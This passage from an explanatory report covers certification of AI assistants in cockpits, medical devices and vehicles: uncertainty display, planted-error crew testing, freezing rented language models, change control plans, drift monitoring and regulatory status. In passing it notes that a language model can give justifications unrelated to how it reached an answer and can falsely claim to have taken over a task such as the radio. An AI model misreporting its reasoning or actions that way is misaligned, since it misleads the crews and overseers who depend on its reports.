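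Like majority voting, this method misses errors that the model makes every time. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, a model always gets 920 right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets the other 60 wrong half the time, for an error rate of 5%. The assistant asks each question five times and marks the answer as uncertain unless all five answers agree. If wrong answers to a question always match, it marks about 56 of the 60 questions on which the model varies. About 944 answers remain unmarked, and about 22 of them (2.3%) are wrong. The crew is better off as long as it doesn't treat an unmarked answer as a verified one.

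How the display presents uncertainty also matters. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots in a simulator a neural-network aid for detecting and responding to icing. Some pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while others could see its confidence change from moment to moment. Those who saw the changes had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse a response that turned out to be wrong. The aid was far simpler than a language model, but the result should carry over in one respect, which is that a confidence figure for the present situation can help a pilot judge when to be careful in a way that an average cannot.

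The wording of uncertainty also affects how much people rely on a system. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from what appeared to be an AI search engine. Participants agreed with the system less often, and answered more accurately, when its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". Impersonal phrases, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. A cockpit display would need a standard symbol or phrase for each degree of uncertainty, because wording generated by the model might make the same uncertainty sound greater on one flight than on another.

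### Declining to answer

The assistant can withhold an uncertain answer and refer the crew to the manual, instead of showing the answer marked as uncertain. With the model above, it would decline about 6% of ordinary questions. The model's answers are likely to vary more often in emergencies. If they varied on 30% of emergency questions, the assistant would decline about 28% of those questions, when the crew had the least time to look things up. An applicant who reports only the overall rate would hide this difference.

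The crew must be able to tell "no answer" from "no problem found", so an empty box is a poor way to show either. A refusal to answer also has to come early enough to be useful. If a crew has 40 seconds and needs 30 to find the right page, an assistant that spends 20 seconds on repeated answers before giving up does harm, because it leaves them 10 seconds too few. Conventional software can enforce a deadline of, say, five seconds.

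EASA asks for training and procedures for when the system detects that it is outside its operational domain or that its confidence is low. Users should also learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them. This would meet part of the pilots' objection, but only for cases the system can detect.

### Explanations that fit the time available

EASA considers an explanation relevant if it lets the user judge whether the AI's decision or action is appropriate. Such an explanation might include the goal, the context the AI considered, how it weighted each factor, any trade-off between risk and cost, and the data sources. A user could not absorb all of that in an emergency, because a 60-word explanation takes 18 seconds to read at 200 words a minute.

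EASA divides explanations by when they are useful. In training, pilots learn how the system generally works, and later use that knowledge to interpret what it does. During a flight, they need information before the system takes any action that affects how they fly. EASA's example is an AI that can lower the landing gear, which changes the aircraft's performance. The crew should know before the AI lowers it, partly so that they aren't startled. In a time-critical situation, the explanation can wait until afterwards.

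A familiar format also saves time. Researchers working on computer agents for British air traffic control have to show controllers what an agent intends to do. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin* (2026) proposes presenting an agent's plans in the strip format that controllers already use to track flights, so that they can assess the plans as they would a colleague's.

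Explanations can make an AI's wrong answers more convincing. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of reviews and answer logic questions with an AI's help. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right, and didn't improve the joint performance of person and AI beyond what showing the AI's confidence scores achieved. The participants were members of the public doing low-stakes tasks, but a pilot with ten seconds to decide may have no better way to judge a fluent explanation.

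EASA's guidance may add to this problem. It suggests that the level of detail in an explanation could depend partly on how much the user trusts the system, since a trusting user may accept a shorter one. But people who trust the system too readily most need a reason to check it. It would be safer to set a minimum level of detail for each task, based on the consequences of an error and the time available, and let users choose more but not less.

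EASA also requires applicants to ensure that explanations are valid, but does not specify how in Issue 02. The air traffic framework would establish validity by having people assess the agents' planning. Controllers can judge whether a stated reason makes sense but not whether it was the actual reason, because a language model can write a sensible justification for an answer it reached another way. An explanation that points to evidence, such as a page in the manual or a gauge reading, is still useful because the pilot can check the evidence without knowing how the model worked. The software should store the explanation with the answer, since an explanation generated later may give a different reason.

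### Entering a judgement before seeing the AI's

If wrong AI suggestions influence users, designers can ask them to commit to their own answer first. For example, a radiologist would enter a rating, or a pilot would select a likely fault, before the display shows the AI's answer.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. People made their own choice before seeing the suggestion, saw it only on request, or saw it after a delay. The 199 participants, who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals, accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but they least liked the designs that worked best.

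Experts may become too attached to their first answer. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to identify findings in X-ray images with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer first did not lengthen the task.

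The measure is therefore most useful when the AI's errors are more dangerous than the human mistakes that would go uncorrected if people ignored the AI. Each recorded answer also shows what the person would have decided alone, so the applicant can measure how often the person and the AI make the same mistake, which it needs to know anyway. The measure suits a radiologist's routine work better than an engine fire, when a pilot should start the memorised steps at once.

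### Confirming, overriding and changing modes

Pilots already cross-check each other's important actions, and EASA wants an AI system to request a similar check where procedures call for one. At Level 2A, feedback should come early enough for the user to veto an action. A "confirm" button formally meets this requirement, but people who press it hundreds of times a year without finding an error will probably stop reading the text above it. A better request makes users enter something the software can compare with its proposal. For instance, before opening the crossfeed valve, the assistant could ask the pilot to read the gauges and select the emptier tank, then proceed only if the selection matched its proposal.

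When a model's outputs vary, the software has to carry out exactly what the person approved. If it calls the model again after the pilot presses "confirm", the new output may name a different pump. The software should instead store the proposed action, display it, and execute the stored version once the pilot confirms, or cancel it if the readings have changed since it was proposed.

After a crew rejects "open the valve", a model could propose "balance the tanks" a minute later, and the crew might not realise that this is the same action. Software that stores the action as well as the wording can recognise the repeat and block it unless there is new evidence. The override should be a physical switch or a fixed command that bypasses the model, because the model may misinterpret "no, stop that".

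EASA also wants the system to choose how it contacts the user, for example with a visual message when the pilot is listening to the radio. This is sensible in a busy cockpit, but it could make the system's requests harder to find. A designer could show every request in the same place and add a sound or vibration when necessary.

At Level 2B, tasks can pass between the pilot and the AI during the flight. EASA's example is a pilot who tells the AI to handle communication for the rest of the journey. If the pilot wrongly thinks that the AI is still answering the radio, nobody will answer calls. A fixed indicator should therefore show who has each task. Conventional software should control the indicator from the system's actual state, because the model can generate a message that it has taken over the radio when it hasn't.

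Speech adds another source of error. EASA expects a system that accepts spoken language to acknowledge what the user wants and to make a wrong interpretation easy to detect. If a pilot asks to turn off the left pumps and the system registers "right", the reply "right pumps off, confirm" reveals the mistake, which "understood" would hide. The system should also notify users when they may have misunderstood it, which involves monitoring what the crew does after a message.

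### Assistants in use

In a large study with ordinary patients, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, evaluated some of these measures at 15 clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, run by Penda Health. An assistant called AI Consult used an OpenAI language model to check the clinician's notes and decisions in the background and returned one of three colours. Green meant no concerns, yellow meant moderate concerns that the clinician could choose to read, and red meant a possible danger, with a message the clinician had to read before continuing. Clinicians entered their own assessment first, so the design combined a fixed format, graded alerts and a human judgement made before the AI's.

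The study covered 39,849 patient visits to clinicians with and without the assistant, and independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records. Clinicians who had the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients' reports of how they felt afterwards did not differ significantly between the groups. Penda had also coached its staff to use the alerts, and OpenAI took part in the research, so the improvement can't be credited to the interface alone.

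The result is still encouraging, because the assistant reduced errors in real work without taking over any decisions. For certification, though, the important cases are those where a clinician made a dangerous mistake and the display stayed green. An average improvement doesn't show how often that happens, or whether clinicians check their own work less carefully once they expect a warning. In the simulated consultations in Spain, where doctors leaned towards the assistant's wrong diagnoses, the order was reversed, with the AI offering diagnoses first and the doctors then deciding whether to adopt them. The two studies differ in too many other ways to prove that the order made the difference, but it would be worth testing directly.

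Work in aviation is at an earlier stage. Ryan reports that FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial, was one of ten finalists in an EASA competition in September 2026. It helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty, and the company intends its reasoning to be traceable. Ryan gives no results from trials with crews. *Human System Exploration for the AI-based flight deck decision support system IPAS* (Würfel and Flemisch, 2024) describes research at the German Aerospace Center on how to tailor an adviser's explanations to airline pilots while colleagues build the system. In Britain, Project Bluebird, a collaboration between the air traffic provider NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, produced *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026). These projects can help designers build a good interface,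 but an applicant would still have to measure how often crews using it catch an error.

### Testing the interface with planted errors

Engineers can't calculate that figure from the design. Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues point out in *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation* that fault trees and similar techniques are unsuitable for analysing human performance because they don't handle dependencies or changing situations well enough. Applicants have to measure the figure by having people use the interface with errors planted in it.

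They can't test every output. Emergo by UL, a consultancy for medical device makers, recommends sorting an AI's outputs into categories and testing representative examples of each, as manufacturers already do with alarms. This works for alarms because those in one category share a fixed format. Two sentences from a language model can belong to the same category and differ in the one word that misleads the reader, so each category needs several examples. For the fuel imbalance, they might include these:

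| What the assistant displays | What the crew should do |
|---|---|
| The right checklist, in three different wordings | Follow it |
| The right checklist with a wrong explanation | Follow it but disregard the explanation |
| The wrong checklist, marked as uncertain | Check the gauges and reject it |
| The wrong checklist, with no sign of uncertainty | Reject it |
| No answer | Use the ordinary checklist |
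| The right checklist, with no mention of falling cabin pressure | Deal with the cabin pressure first |

A test could then run as follows:

1. Testers collect a large number of outputs from the real system and estimate how often each category occurs.
2. They choose examples of each, write any rare errors that did not turn up, and save them, so that different crews see exactly the same text.
3. Each crew flies a realistic session in which most outputs are correct and one is wrong. If half were wrong, crews would become far more suspicious than they would be in service.
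4. Testers record whether the crew detects the error, how long it takes, and whether the correction works. They also record how often crews reject correct outputs.
5. Other crews fly the same scenarios without the assistant, to show whether it helps at all.

The time operators take to detect and correct errors should be judged against a deadline. If a crew has 90 seconds before a wrong valve setting becomes dangerous, a correction after 100 seconds counts as a miss. The average detection time could be 40 seconds even if several corrections came too late.

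How much the test can show depends on the number of crews. Sixty sessions without a miss put an upper limit of about 5% on the miss rate, but only for the mixture of errors that the crews faced. If the crews are split equally among six kinds of error, each kind is tested on only ten crews, and its upper limit is 26%. Running more trials with the same crews is a poor substitute for testing new ones, because a crew that has already met a planted error will be looking for the next. Airlines could collect more data during regular simulator training. With 1,000 planted errors of one kind and no misses, the upper limit for that kind would fall to 0.3%.

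The results become more useful when testers combine them with the frequencies from step 1. If errors of kind *i* occur in a share *qᵢ* of answers and crews miss a share *mᵢ* of them, the share of answers with an uncorrected error is

*q*₁*m*₁ + *q*₂*m*₂ + …

Suppose the assistant selects the wrong checklist once in 10,000 answers and crews miss 20% of those errors, while it gives a wrong explanation once in 1,000 answers and crews miss 60%. Crews would then leave 2 wrong checklists and 60 wrong explanations uncorrected per 100,000 answers. The designers should still start with the checklists if a wrong one could drain both tanks and a wrong explanation usually has no effect.

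## Keeping an approval valid when the model changes

Error rates measured with planted errors apply only to the version that the crews used. If the supplier later replaces the language model, the new model may select the wrong checklist more often, or describe a wrong checklist more convincingly. An approval therefore covers a particular configuration, which is a set of stated software and data versions on stated hardware. Anyone who wants to change part of the configuration first carries out an impact analysis to work out what the change could affect and which tests to repeat.

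Traceability limits how much conventional software has to be retested after a change. If a programmer changes how a program rounds the fuel quantity, the records show which requirements and tests involve that code. A neural network has no such records. Retraining a runway detector on pictures of snow can also change how it processes dry runways, so its developers have to repeat all the tests of the model. They can keep the evidence about parts they haven't changed, such as the cameras or a safety monitor whose guarantee doesn't depend on the model.

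### Learned and learning systems

An impact analysis is possible only if changes happen at definite moments. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* therefore separates "learned" AI from "learning" AI. A learned system uses a frozen model. Its developers may collect data in service and train a better version, but they must assure each version before anyone uses it. A learning system keeps changing while it operates.

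The FAA's first approvals will concentrate on learned systems, because nobody can qualify every version of a learning system, which keeps changing in use. If 200 aircraft each carried a network that adapted once a day, they would produce 73,000 versions in a year. Some might be worse than the original, for example if a network adapted to a faulty sensor. The evidence would have to show that the learning process can produce only safe versions, and the FAA suggests this may need new rules, such as recurrent certification. In 2024 it thought harmonised methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. It gave learning systems a lower priority and expected them to stay at the discovery stage for more than three years.

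Some theory exists for narrower tasks. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) covers limits on the false positive rate of software that judges one study after another while its decision procedure keeps changing. For example, the software might judge whether a drug product is equivalent to an existing one. It can also refer a study to a human expert. Steering an aircraft is much harder to reduce to decisions of this kind.

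Some systems don't fit either category exactly. The FAA describes learned AI as "fixed and deterministic", but a language model that samples its outputs is fixed and not deterministic. A model with frozen parameters can still behave differently from week to week if the software around it saves notes from earlier conversations and adds them to later questions. An assessor should treat that memory as learning, or require the manufacturer to clear it before each flight.

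### A language model that its supplier controls

Freezing a language model is hardest when a company rents access to it on the supplier's servers. The supplier may update the model without changing its name. It may reroute some requests to a smaller model at busy times, or to a data centre with different chips. Eventually it will retire the model on a date of its own choosing. If the supplier gives six months' notice and a new assessment takes nine, the cockpit assistant will be out of service for three months.

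For an approval to mean anything, the company has to fix at least these parts:

| Part | How it could change unnoticed | How to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the model's parameters) | The supplier retrains or compresses the model | Keep a copy, and check that the file hasn't changed |
| Prompt (the instructions sent with each question) | A template inserts the date, or the supplier adds instructions | Record the complete text the model receives |
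| Retrieval sources (the documents the assistant searches) | Someone revises a manual or rebuilds the search index | Release documents and index together under a version number |
| Sampling settings | The supplier changes the default temperature | Set every value explicitly |
| Serving software | New kernels, batching rules or content filters | Stay on one version |
| Hardware | A different type of chip | Name the chip, or test on each type |

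A company that has the weights and its own processor can control everything listed in the table. A company that rents access depends on its contract, which should at least guarantee a dated version of the model, forbid rerouting and set a notice period.

The company can also test for unannounced changes by regularly asking the model the same questions. If an update affects 1% of answers, a set of 300 questions has a 95% chance of including at least one whose answer changed. But the wording of answers on a shared server can vary even when the model hasn't changed, so the company would have to compare error rates instead. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 2% to 3%, at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 3,800 marked answers from each version.

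Medical regulators face the same problem. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it describes as neither draft nor final guidance. The law firm Covington reports in its summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), that the device manufacturer has to evaluate the finished device. The FDA asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to changes in another company's model. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) lists master files for such models among the discussion paper's topics. A supplier uses a master file to give the FDA confidential information without showing it to the device manufacturer. A master file would help the FDA assess a model, but it wouldn't stop the supplier from changing the model.

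### Approving changes in advance

Repeating the whole approval for every update is slow. Since December 2022, American law has let the FDA authorise a set of future changes along with a medical device, in a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI-enabled device should contain, and the current edition, which the FDA issued in August 2025, keeps the same three parts. The process works as follows:

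1. The manufacturer describes each planned modification. It must be specific and testable, and it must keep the device within its intended use. The description also covers how often updates will happen, whether software will install them automatically, and whether every device will get the same one.
2. The manufacturer writes a modification protocol. This sets out where new data will come from, how to keep test data separate from training data, how to retrain the model, what results the new version must achieve, and how to install it and inform users.
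3. In an impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device.
5. When a new version is ready, the manufacturer follows the protocol. If the version passes, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. If it fails and the fault lies in the change itself, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change.

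One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the software's sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original's. If the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new application to claim this improvement, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. Departing from the protocol usually requires a new application too, and can make the device illegal to sell.

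If each version may be up to two percentage points less sensitive than the last, five updates could lower sensitivity by ten points without any of them failing the comparison. The FDA therefore wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original and the previous one. Repeated attempts weaken this check, as they do a safety monitor, because a manufacturer that tests enough bad versions will probably find one that passes by luck. The FDA asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will avoid learning too much about it, but a fresh test set for the final candidate would be a stronger safeguard.

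*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how developers updated Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, under such a plan. The new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity. The developers also compared it with the previous version in patient subgroups to confirm that it was no worse.

Few manufacturers have used predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, found them for 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Two other sources give higher rates. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found 28 plans among 168 devices from 2024,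 and *2025 Year in Review*, by the consultancy Innolitics, found 30 among 295 from 2025. Together they found 58 plans in two years, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three, so the studies must have used different records or definitions. Even the highest rate is one device in six. Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity and say that the barriers are still unidentified.

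A plan of this kind suits a manufacturer that controls its own retraining. It doesn't help one that rents a language model, because the manufacturer can't describe or test a change that the supplier hasn't announced. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that a plan is not permission for "unrestricted model replacement". The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that the provider defined at the first assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

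### Software updates in vehicles

Car makers already send updates to millions of vehicles over the air. UN Regulation No. 156 governs these updates in the European Union, Japan and other places where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. A manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its update management system. It must identify the approved software in each vehicle and assess whether an update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority before releasing the update. If installation fails, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state.

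The vehicle authority thus approves the manufacturer's process for judging changes, while the FDA approves the particular changes in a plan. The vehicle approach is more flexible, but it relies on the manufacturer to recognise which changes matter. Manufacturers can judge this more easily for a new radio menu than for a retrained network that detects pedestrians.

In the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars, updates need no approval in advance. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than 2 million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks that drivers are paying attention, and delivered the changes as a software update. The following April, after further crashes, the US road safety regulator began investigating whether the changes were adequate. Updates can reach drivers quickly this way, but drivers may be using them before anyone outside the company has checked that they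 work.

### Detecting drift in service

A frozen model can become less accurate when its surroundings change, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner or an airport repaints its runway markings. This is called drift. The FAA would handle such changes through the programme that already monitors the safety of aircraft in service.

Monitoring the inputs takes the least work, since software can compare this month's images with the test images without knowing the right answers. But it can flag harmless changes and miss harmful ones. Measuring accuracy directly requires people to check a sample of outputs. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* lists both methods among the options in the FDA's paper, along with periodically repeating the tests from the original approval.

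Whoever monitors the system needs a threshold for acting. Suppose an assistant was approved with an error rate of 1%, and experts check 200 of its answers a week. They would expect to find two errors a week on average. If they withdrew the assistant whenever they found four or more, they would withdraw a sound system about once every seven weeks. With a threshold of seven, they would do so about once every four and a half years. If the error rate then rose to 3%, they would take two and a half weeks on average to notice. At 10,000 answers a week, the assistant would give about 500 extra wrong answers in that time. Releasing an update to a few users first would reduce this number.

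Sampling works much less well for rare failures. If the rate of a dangerous error rose from one in 100,000 answers to one in 10,000, experts marking 200 answers a week would take 50 weeks on average to find one example. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in exchange for more monitoring. That could be reasonable for common errors that are easy to correct, but not for rare, fatal ones. For those, operators need to track more frequent warning signs, such as how often the safety monitor rejects a proposal or a pilot overrides one.

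A second language model could score many more answers than people can, but its supplier may change it too, which would shift the assistant's scores even if the assistant stayed the same. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on change plans sets no validation thresholds for such AI judges, and that the methods for separating drift in the judge from drift in the system rest mainly on preprints. It proposes an independent clinical evaluation of any update that a judge has selected. Manufacturers could also have the judge regularly re-score a fixed set of answers that experts have already scored.

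Detecting a problem is useful only if someone can act on it. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they have criteria for returning devices to an earlier version. With a rented model, the earlier version may no longer exist, so the company needs a way to work without the assistant.

### Recording what the system displayed

Investigators who replay an accident with a model whose outputs vary may get a different answer from the one the crew read. If the harmful answer appears on average once in 1,000 runs, investigators who repeat the question 100 times have about a 90% chance of never getting it. They can't repeat the question at all if the supplier has retired the model.

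The equipment should therefore record the output itself and exactly what it displayed. It should also record the question, the documents retrieved, the sensor readings, the version of every part in the configuration, and what the crew did next. These records help investigators, and according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA also has in mind using them to monitor safe use and to support the applicant's continuing safety assessment. They can also supply realistic questions for testing the next version, though records from medical systems contain patients' private information and need protection.

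Rerunning the model still helps investigators estimate how often it gives the harmful answer, which is a reason to keep a working copy of every approved version.

### Whether freezing a model preserves its faults

Critics object that a frozen model keeps its known faults. Suppose an assistant gives a particular wrong answer once in 10,000 questions, and crews ask it a million questions a month. If retesting a corrected version takes six months, they will receive 600 wrong answers that the company already knows how to prevent. The FAA acknowledges that the need for assurance limits how often developers can update a system, and wants proportionate methods for assuring revisions.

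But a hurried update can do more harm than the fault it corrects. If the new version has an unnoticed error that appears once in 1,000 answers, crews will receive 1,000 wrong answers a month instead of 100. A version that is more accurate overall can also be worse on some questions. If accuracy rises from 95% to 97%, the update may have corrected 3% of the answers and introduced errors in another 1%. Crews who had learned when to distrust the old version would not expect these new errors.

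The objection is strongest against freezing everything for as long as the product is in service, because some parts have to change for safety reasons. An assistant whose sources are frozen will keep quoting last year's manual, which is dangerous, so the company needs a routine for testing and releasing new documents.

Engineers can often correct an urgent fault outside the model by adding a fixed rule that blocks the wrong answer and refers the crew to the manual. They can test that rule by itself in days. The prompt affects every answer, so the company would have to test the model again after even a simple change to it. If no narrow correction exists and the fault could kill someone, the operator should switch the function off until a tested version is ready. An authority could ask for this plan before approval, including who can order the function switched off and how quickly that would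 take effect on every aircraft.

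## Where certification is mandatory and which AI it covers

An authority can ask for a shutdown plan before approval only if the law requires its approval in the first place. A product that contains AI can be in one of three legal positions:

- The law requires approval, and the authority accepts at least one method of showing that this kind of AI complies.
- The law requires approval, but the authority has no generally accepted method for this kind of AI, so each applicant has to propose one and negotiate.
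- The law allows people to sell or use the product without prior approval, although an authority may order a recall afterwards.

Whether an AI system must be certified depends on where and how people use it, as well as on the industry. If an avionics company builds its cockpit assistant into the instrument panel, the assistant becomes part of the aircraft's approved design. If pilots run the same assistant on a tablet, the airline may need the aviation authority's permission to use it, but nobody certifies the tablet as aircraft equipment. The rules for tablets allow only applications whose failure would have at most a minor effect on safety.

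### Aviation in Europe

European law already requires approval of an aircraft's safety-critical equipment, whether or not it contains AI. EASA is developing a common method for AI under rulemaking task RMT.0742, which began in June 2024. The task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that EASA intends to amend, covering everything from aircraft design to air traffic control and ground handling.

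EASA split its AI rulemaking into general specifications for AI and changes to the rules for each field of aviation. The first proposal, NPA 2025-07, contains only the general specifications and was open for comment from 10 November 2025 to 10 March 2026. EASA can adopt these specifications by its own decision, without a new regulation from the European Commission. To make them part of the binding rules for a field such as aircraft design, it also needs the second proposal. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA would publish this proposal in 2026.

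EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) gives the timetable. An "opinion" here is EASA's formal proposal to the Commission, which then adopts the regulation.

| Part of the work | Planned consultation | Planned later steps |
|---|---|---|
| General AI specifications and guidance | End of 2025 (held on time) | EASA decision in 2027 |
| Rules for the fields named in the EU AI Act | First quarter of 2026 | Opinion in 2026, regulation and EASA decision in 2027 |
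| Rules for other fields, such as aerodromes | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Opinion and regulation in 2028 |

The second proposal is late. Ryan reported on 10 September 2026 that EASA had not yet published it. If EASA published it in October and allowed four months for comments, as it did for the first, the consultation would end in February 2027. EASA had planned to send its opinion to the Commission before then.

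Adoption in 2027 looks optimistic given how long an earlier EASA rule took. According to the same plan, the agency consulted on new collision-avoidance equipment in May 2023 and sent its opinion in June 2024. The Commission adopted the regulation in March 2025, about 22 months after the consultation began. At that pace, an AI proposal published in October 2026 would lead to a regulation in about August 2028, though one earlier case is a weak basis for a forecast.

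EASA's technical guidance is more developed than its rules. EASA accepted comments on Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper until 12 August 2026 and described it as the last issue planned under its current AI roadmap. EASA uses a concept paper to tell applicants what it expects, but following the paper does not guarantee approval.

Until the new rules are in place, EASA handles applications through special conditions and certification review items, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. A special condition is an extra requirement for a product with a novel feature that existing rules don't adequately cover. A certification review item records how the agency and the applicant will settle a particular question. EASA has used both with several manufacturers and equipment suppliers, basing them on its concept papers.

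A trained component in a European aircraft needs approval, but its developer has to agree on a method with EASA for each project. EASA's initial policy rules out trained components at assurance levels A and B.

### Aviation in the United States

The FAA thinks its existing regulations may be enough for frozen models. The regulations require a manufacturer to show that equipment performs its intended function and that the effects of any failure are acceptable, without specifying how engineers must build it. The FAA points out in its roadmap that the same kind of rules were enough when aircraft first used software. A manufacturer that adds AI to an aircraft with a standard airworthiness certificate must have the aircraft certified again.

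The FAA lacks an adequate general method of compliance. Its roadmap concludes that the current guidance for software and complex hardware doesn't work for trained components, which lack the necessary traceability. Its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that assurance of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

The FAA handles this through issue papers, as it did for Collins Aerospace's cruise-level network. It tailors each paper to a project, so a method agreed with one company doesn't automatically apply to others. For example, a second company seeking approval for a network that estimates fuel consumption could learn from the Collins case what kinds of evidence the FAA found useful. It would still have to describe its own data, operating conditions and tests, and get the FAA's agreement.

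Bezzecchi and colleagues call the European approach "standards-first" and the American one "applications-first". Neither has yet produced a method that any applicant can follow. The planned joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, could fill that gap for levels C and D if EASA and the FAA both recognised it, as they did with DO-178C. EASA was concerned that the standard might not be ready in time for its own rulemaking. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend that, until both authorities recognise a standard, they accept each other's findings under the existing US–EU safety agreement and assess some early projects together.

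The FAA also plans to gain experience with AI where legal requirements are less strict. It can permit AI in experimental aircraft without the assurance that an airliner would need, and it considers small drones a good place to start. It suggests that assurance level D may be appropriate for a system on a small drone even if the system's failure could cause loss of control. In an airliner, the same failure would be catastrophic and require level A. Approving a network for a small drone would therefore give the FAA useful experience, but it would not show that the same network was ready for passenger aircraft.

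### Whether any learned airborne component has been approved

The clearest American result is the agreement with Collins at level D, which is one step short of product approval. In Europe, Bezzecchi and colleagues predicted in 2025 that the first formal approvals would come by the end of that year. EASA's September 2026 paper summarising its AI work for Asia-Pacific authorities mentions no approved product. This doesn't prove that none exists, because the paper was about policy and manufacturers often announce equipment approvals themselves. But no publicly documented approval covers a neural network performing a highly critical function in a certified civil aircraft.

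The collision-avoidance system ACAS X complicates the question of which AI certification covers. The FAA describes its decision rules as "weighted risk models developed through machine learning". Aircraft in Europe can already legally use ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, instead of the older system. EASA lists Regulation 2025/520, of 21 March 2025, as the one that allows this.

ACAS X tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers produced the rules as follows:

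1. They wrote a probabilistic model of how two aircraft move during an encounter.
2. They gave each bad outcome a cost, with a collision costing far more than an unnecessary alert.
3. A computer worked backwards through the model and calculated the expected cost of each instruction in each situation.
4. They stored the results in a table, which the equipment looks up in flight.

Suppose the penalty is 10,000 points for a collision and 10 for an instruction to climb. If the chance of a collision is 1 in 200 without the instruction and 1 in 10,000 with it, the expected penalty is 50 points for staying silent and 11 for telling the pilot to climb, so the table would select the climb. If the chance without the instruction were only 1 in 2,000, the expected penalty for staying silent would be 5 points, and silence would be the better choice.

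A computer calculated these decisions from a model that people had written. It learned them only in the sense that nobody wrote them one by one, and it didn't infer them from examples as a neural network does. The table is also fixed and standardised, so equipment manufacturers can treat it as a requirement and check that their software reproduces it exactly. Regulators and the industry satisfied themselves that the table was safe largely by simulating enormous numbers of encounters.

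ACAS X therefore shows that authorities will accept computer-generated decision rules. Makers of a camera-based runway detector can't copy its method, because they have no trusted model for calculating the right answer for every image.

### Road vehicles

In the United States, manufacturers can sell a car without federal approval of its driving software. They certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which cover things such as brakes, lights and crash protection but include no general test of how well software drives. A self-driving car with a conventional steering wheel and pedals can therefore meet all the standards even if it drives badly.

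Removing the steering wheel can create a legal obstacle because some of the standards are written for cars that have one. A manufacturer that can't comply may ask the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for an exemption. The usual exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. The agency then examines whether the unusual design is acceptably safe. It would not do this in advance if the same software drove a car with a steering wheel.

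The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate defects and require recalls, and since 2021 it has ordered companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. States can add their own conditions, and California requires permits to test self-driving cars and to offer them to the public. A permit controls where and how a company may operate, but it does not mean that the federal government has found that the software meets a safety standard.

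Many countries with type approval, where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, apply regulations that governments agree on at the United Nations. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping. The car drives itself on a motorway, and the driver may stop watching the road until the system asks them to take over. The German authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under this regulation in December 2021.

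Regulation 157 doesn't prohibit trained components or tell manufacturers how to build them. The authority audits the manufacturer's safety work and tests how the finished car behaves. Under guidance attached to the regulation, the automated system should avoid any collision that a competent human driver could have avoided. When another car cuts in, the guidance assumes this driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. A car travelling at 60 km/h covers about 19 metres before the braking begins.

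This gives manufacturers an accepted method for one function, which works even if nobody can explain the network that recognises other cars. The method is much less demanding than aviation's approach to catastrophic failures. A few hundred successful cut-in tests can't show that fatal errors are rare enough, so the regulation also relies on the audit and on reports from cars in use.

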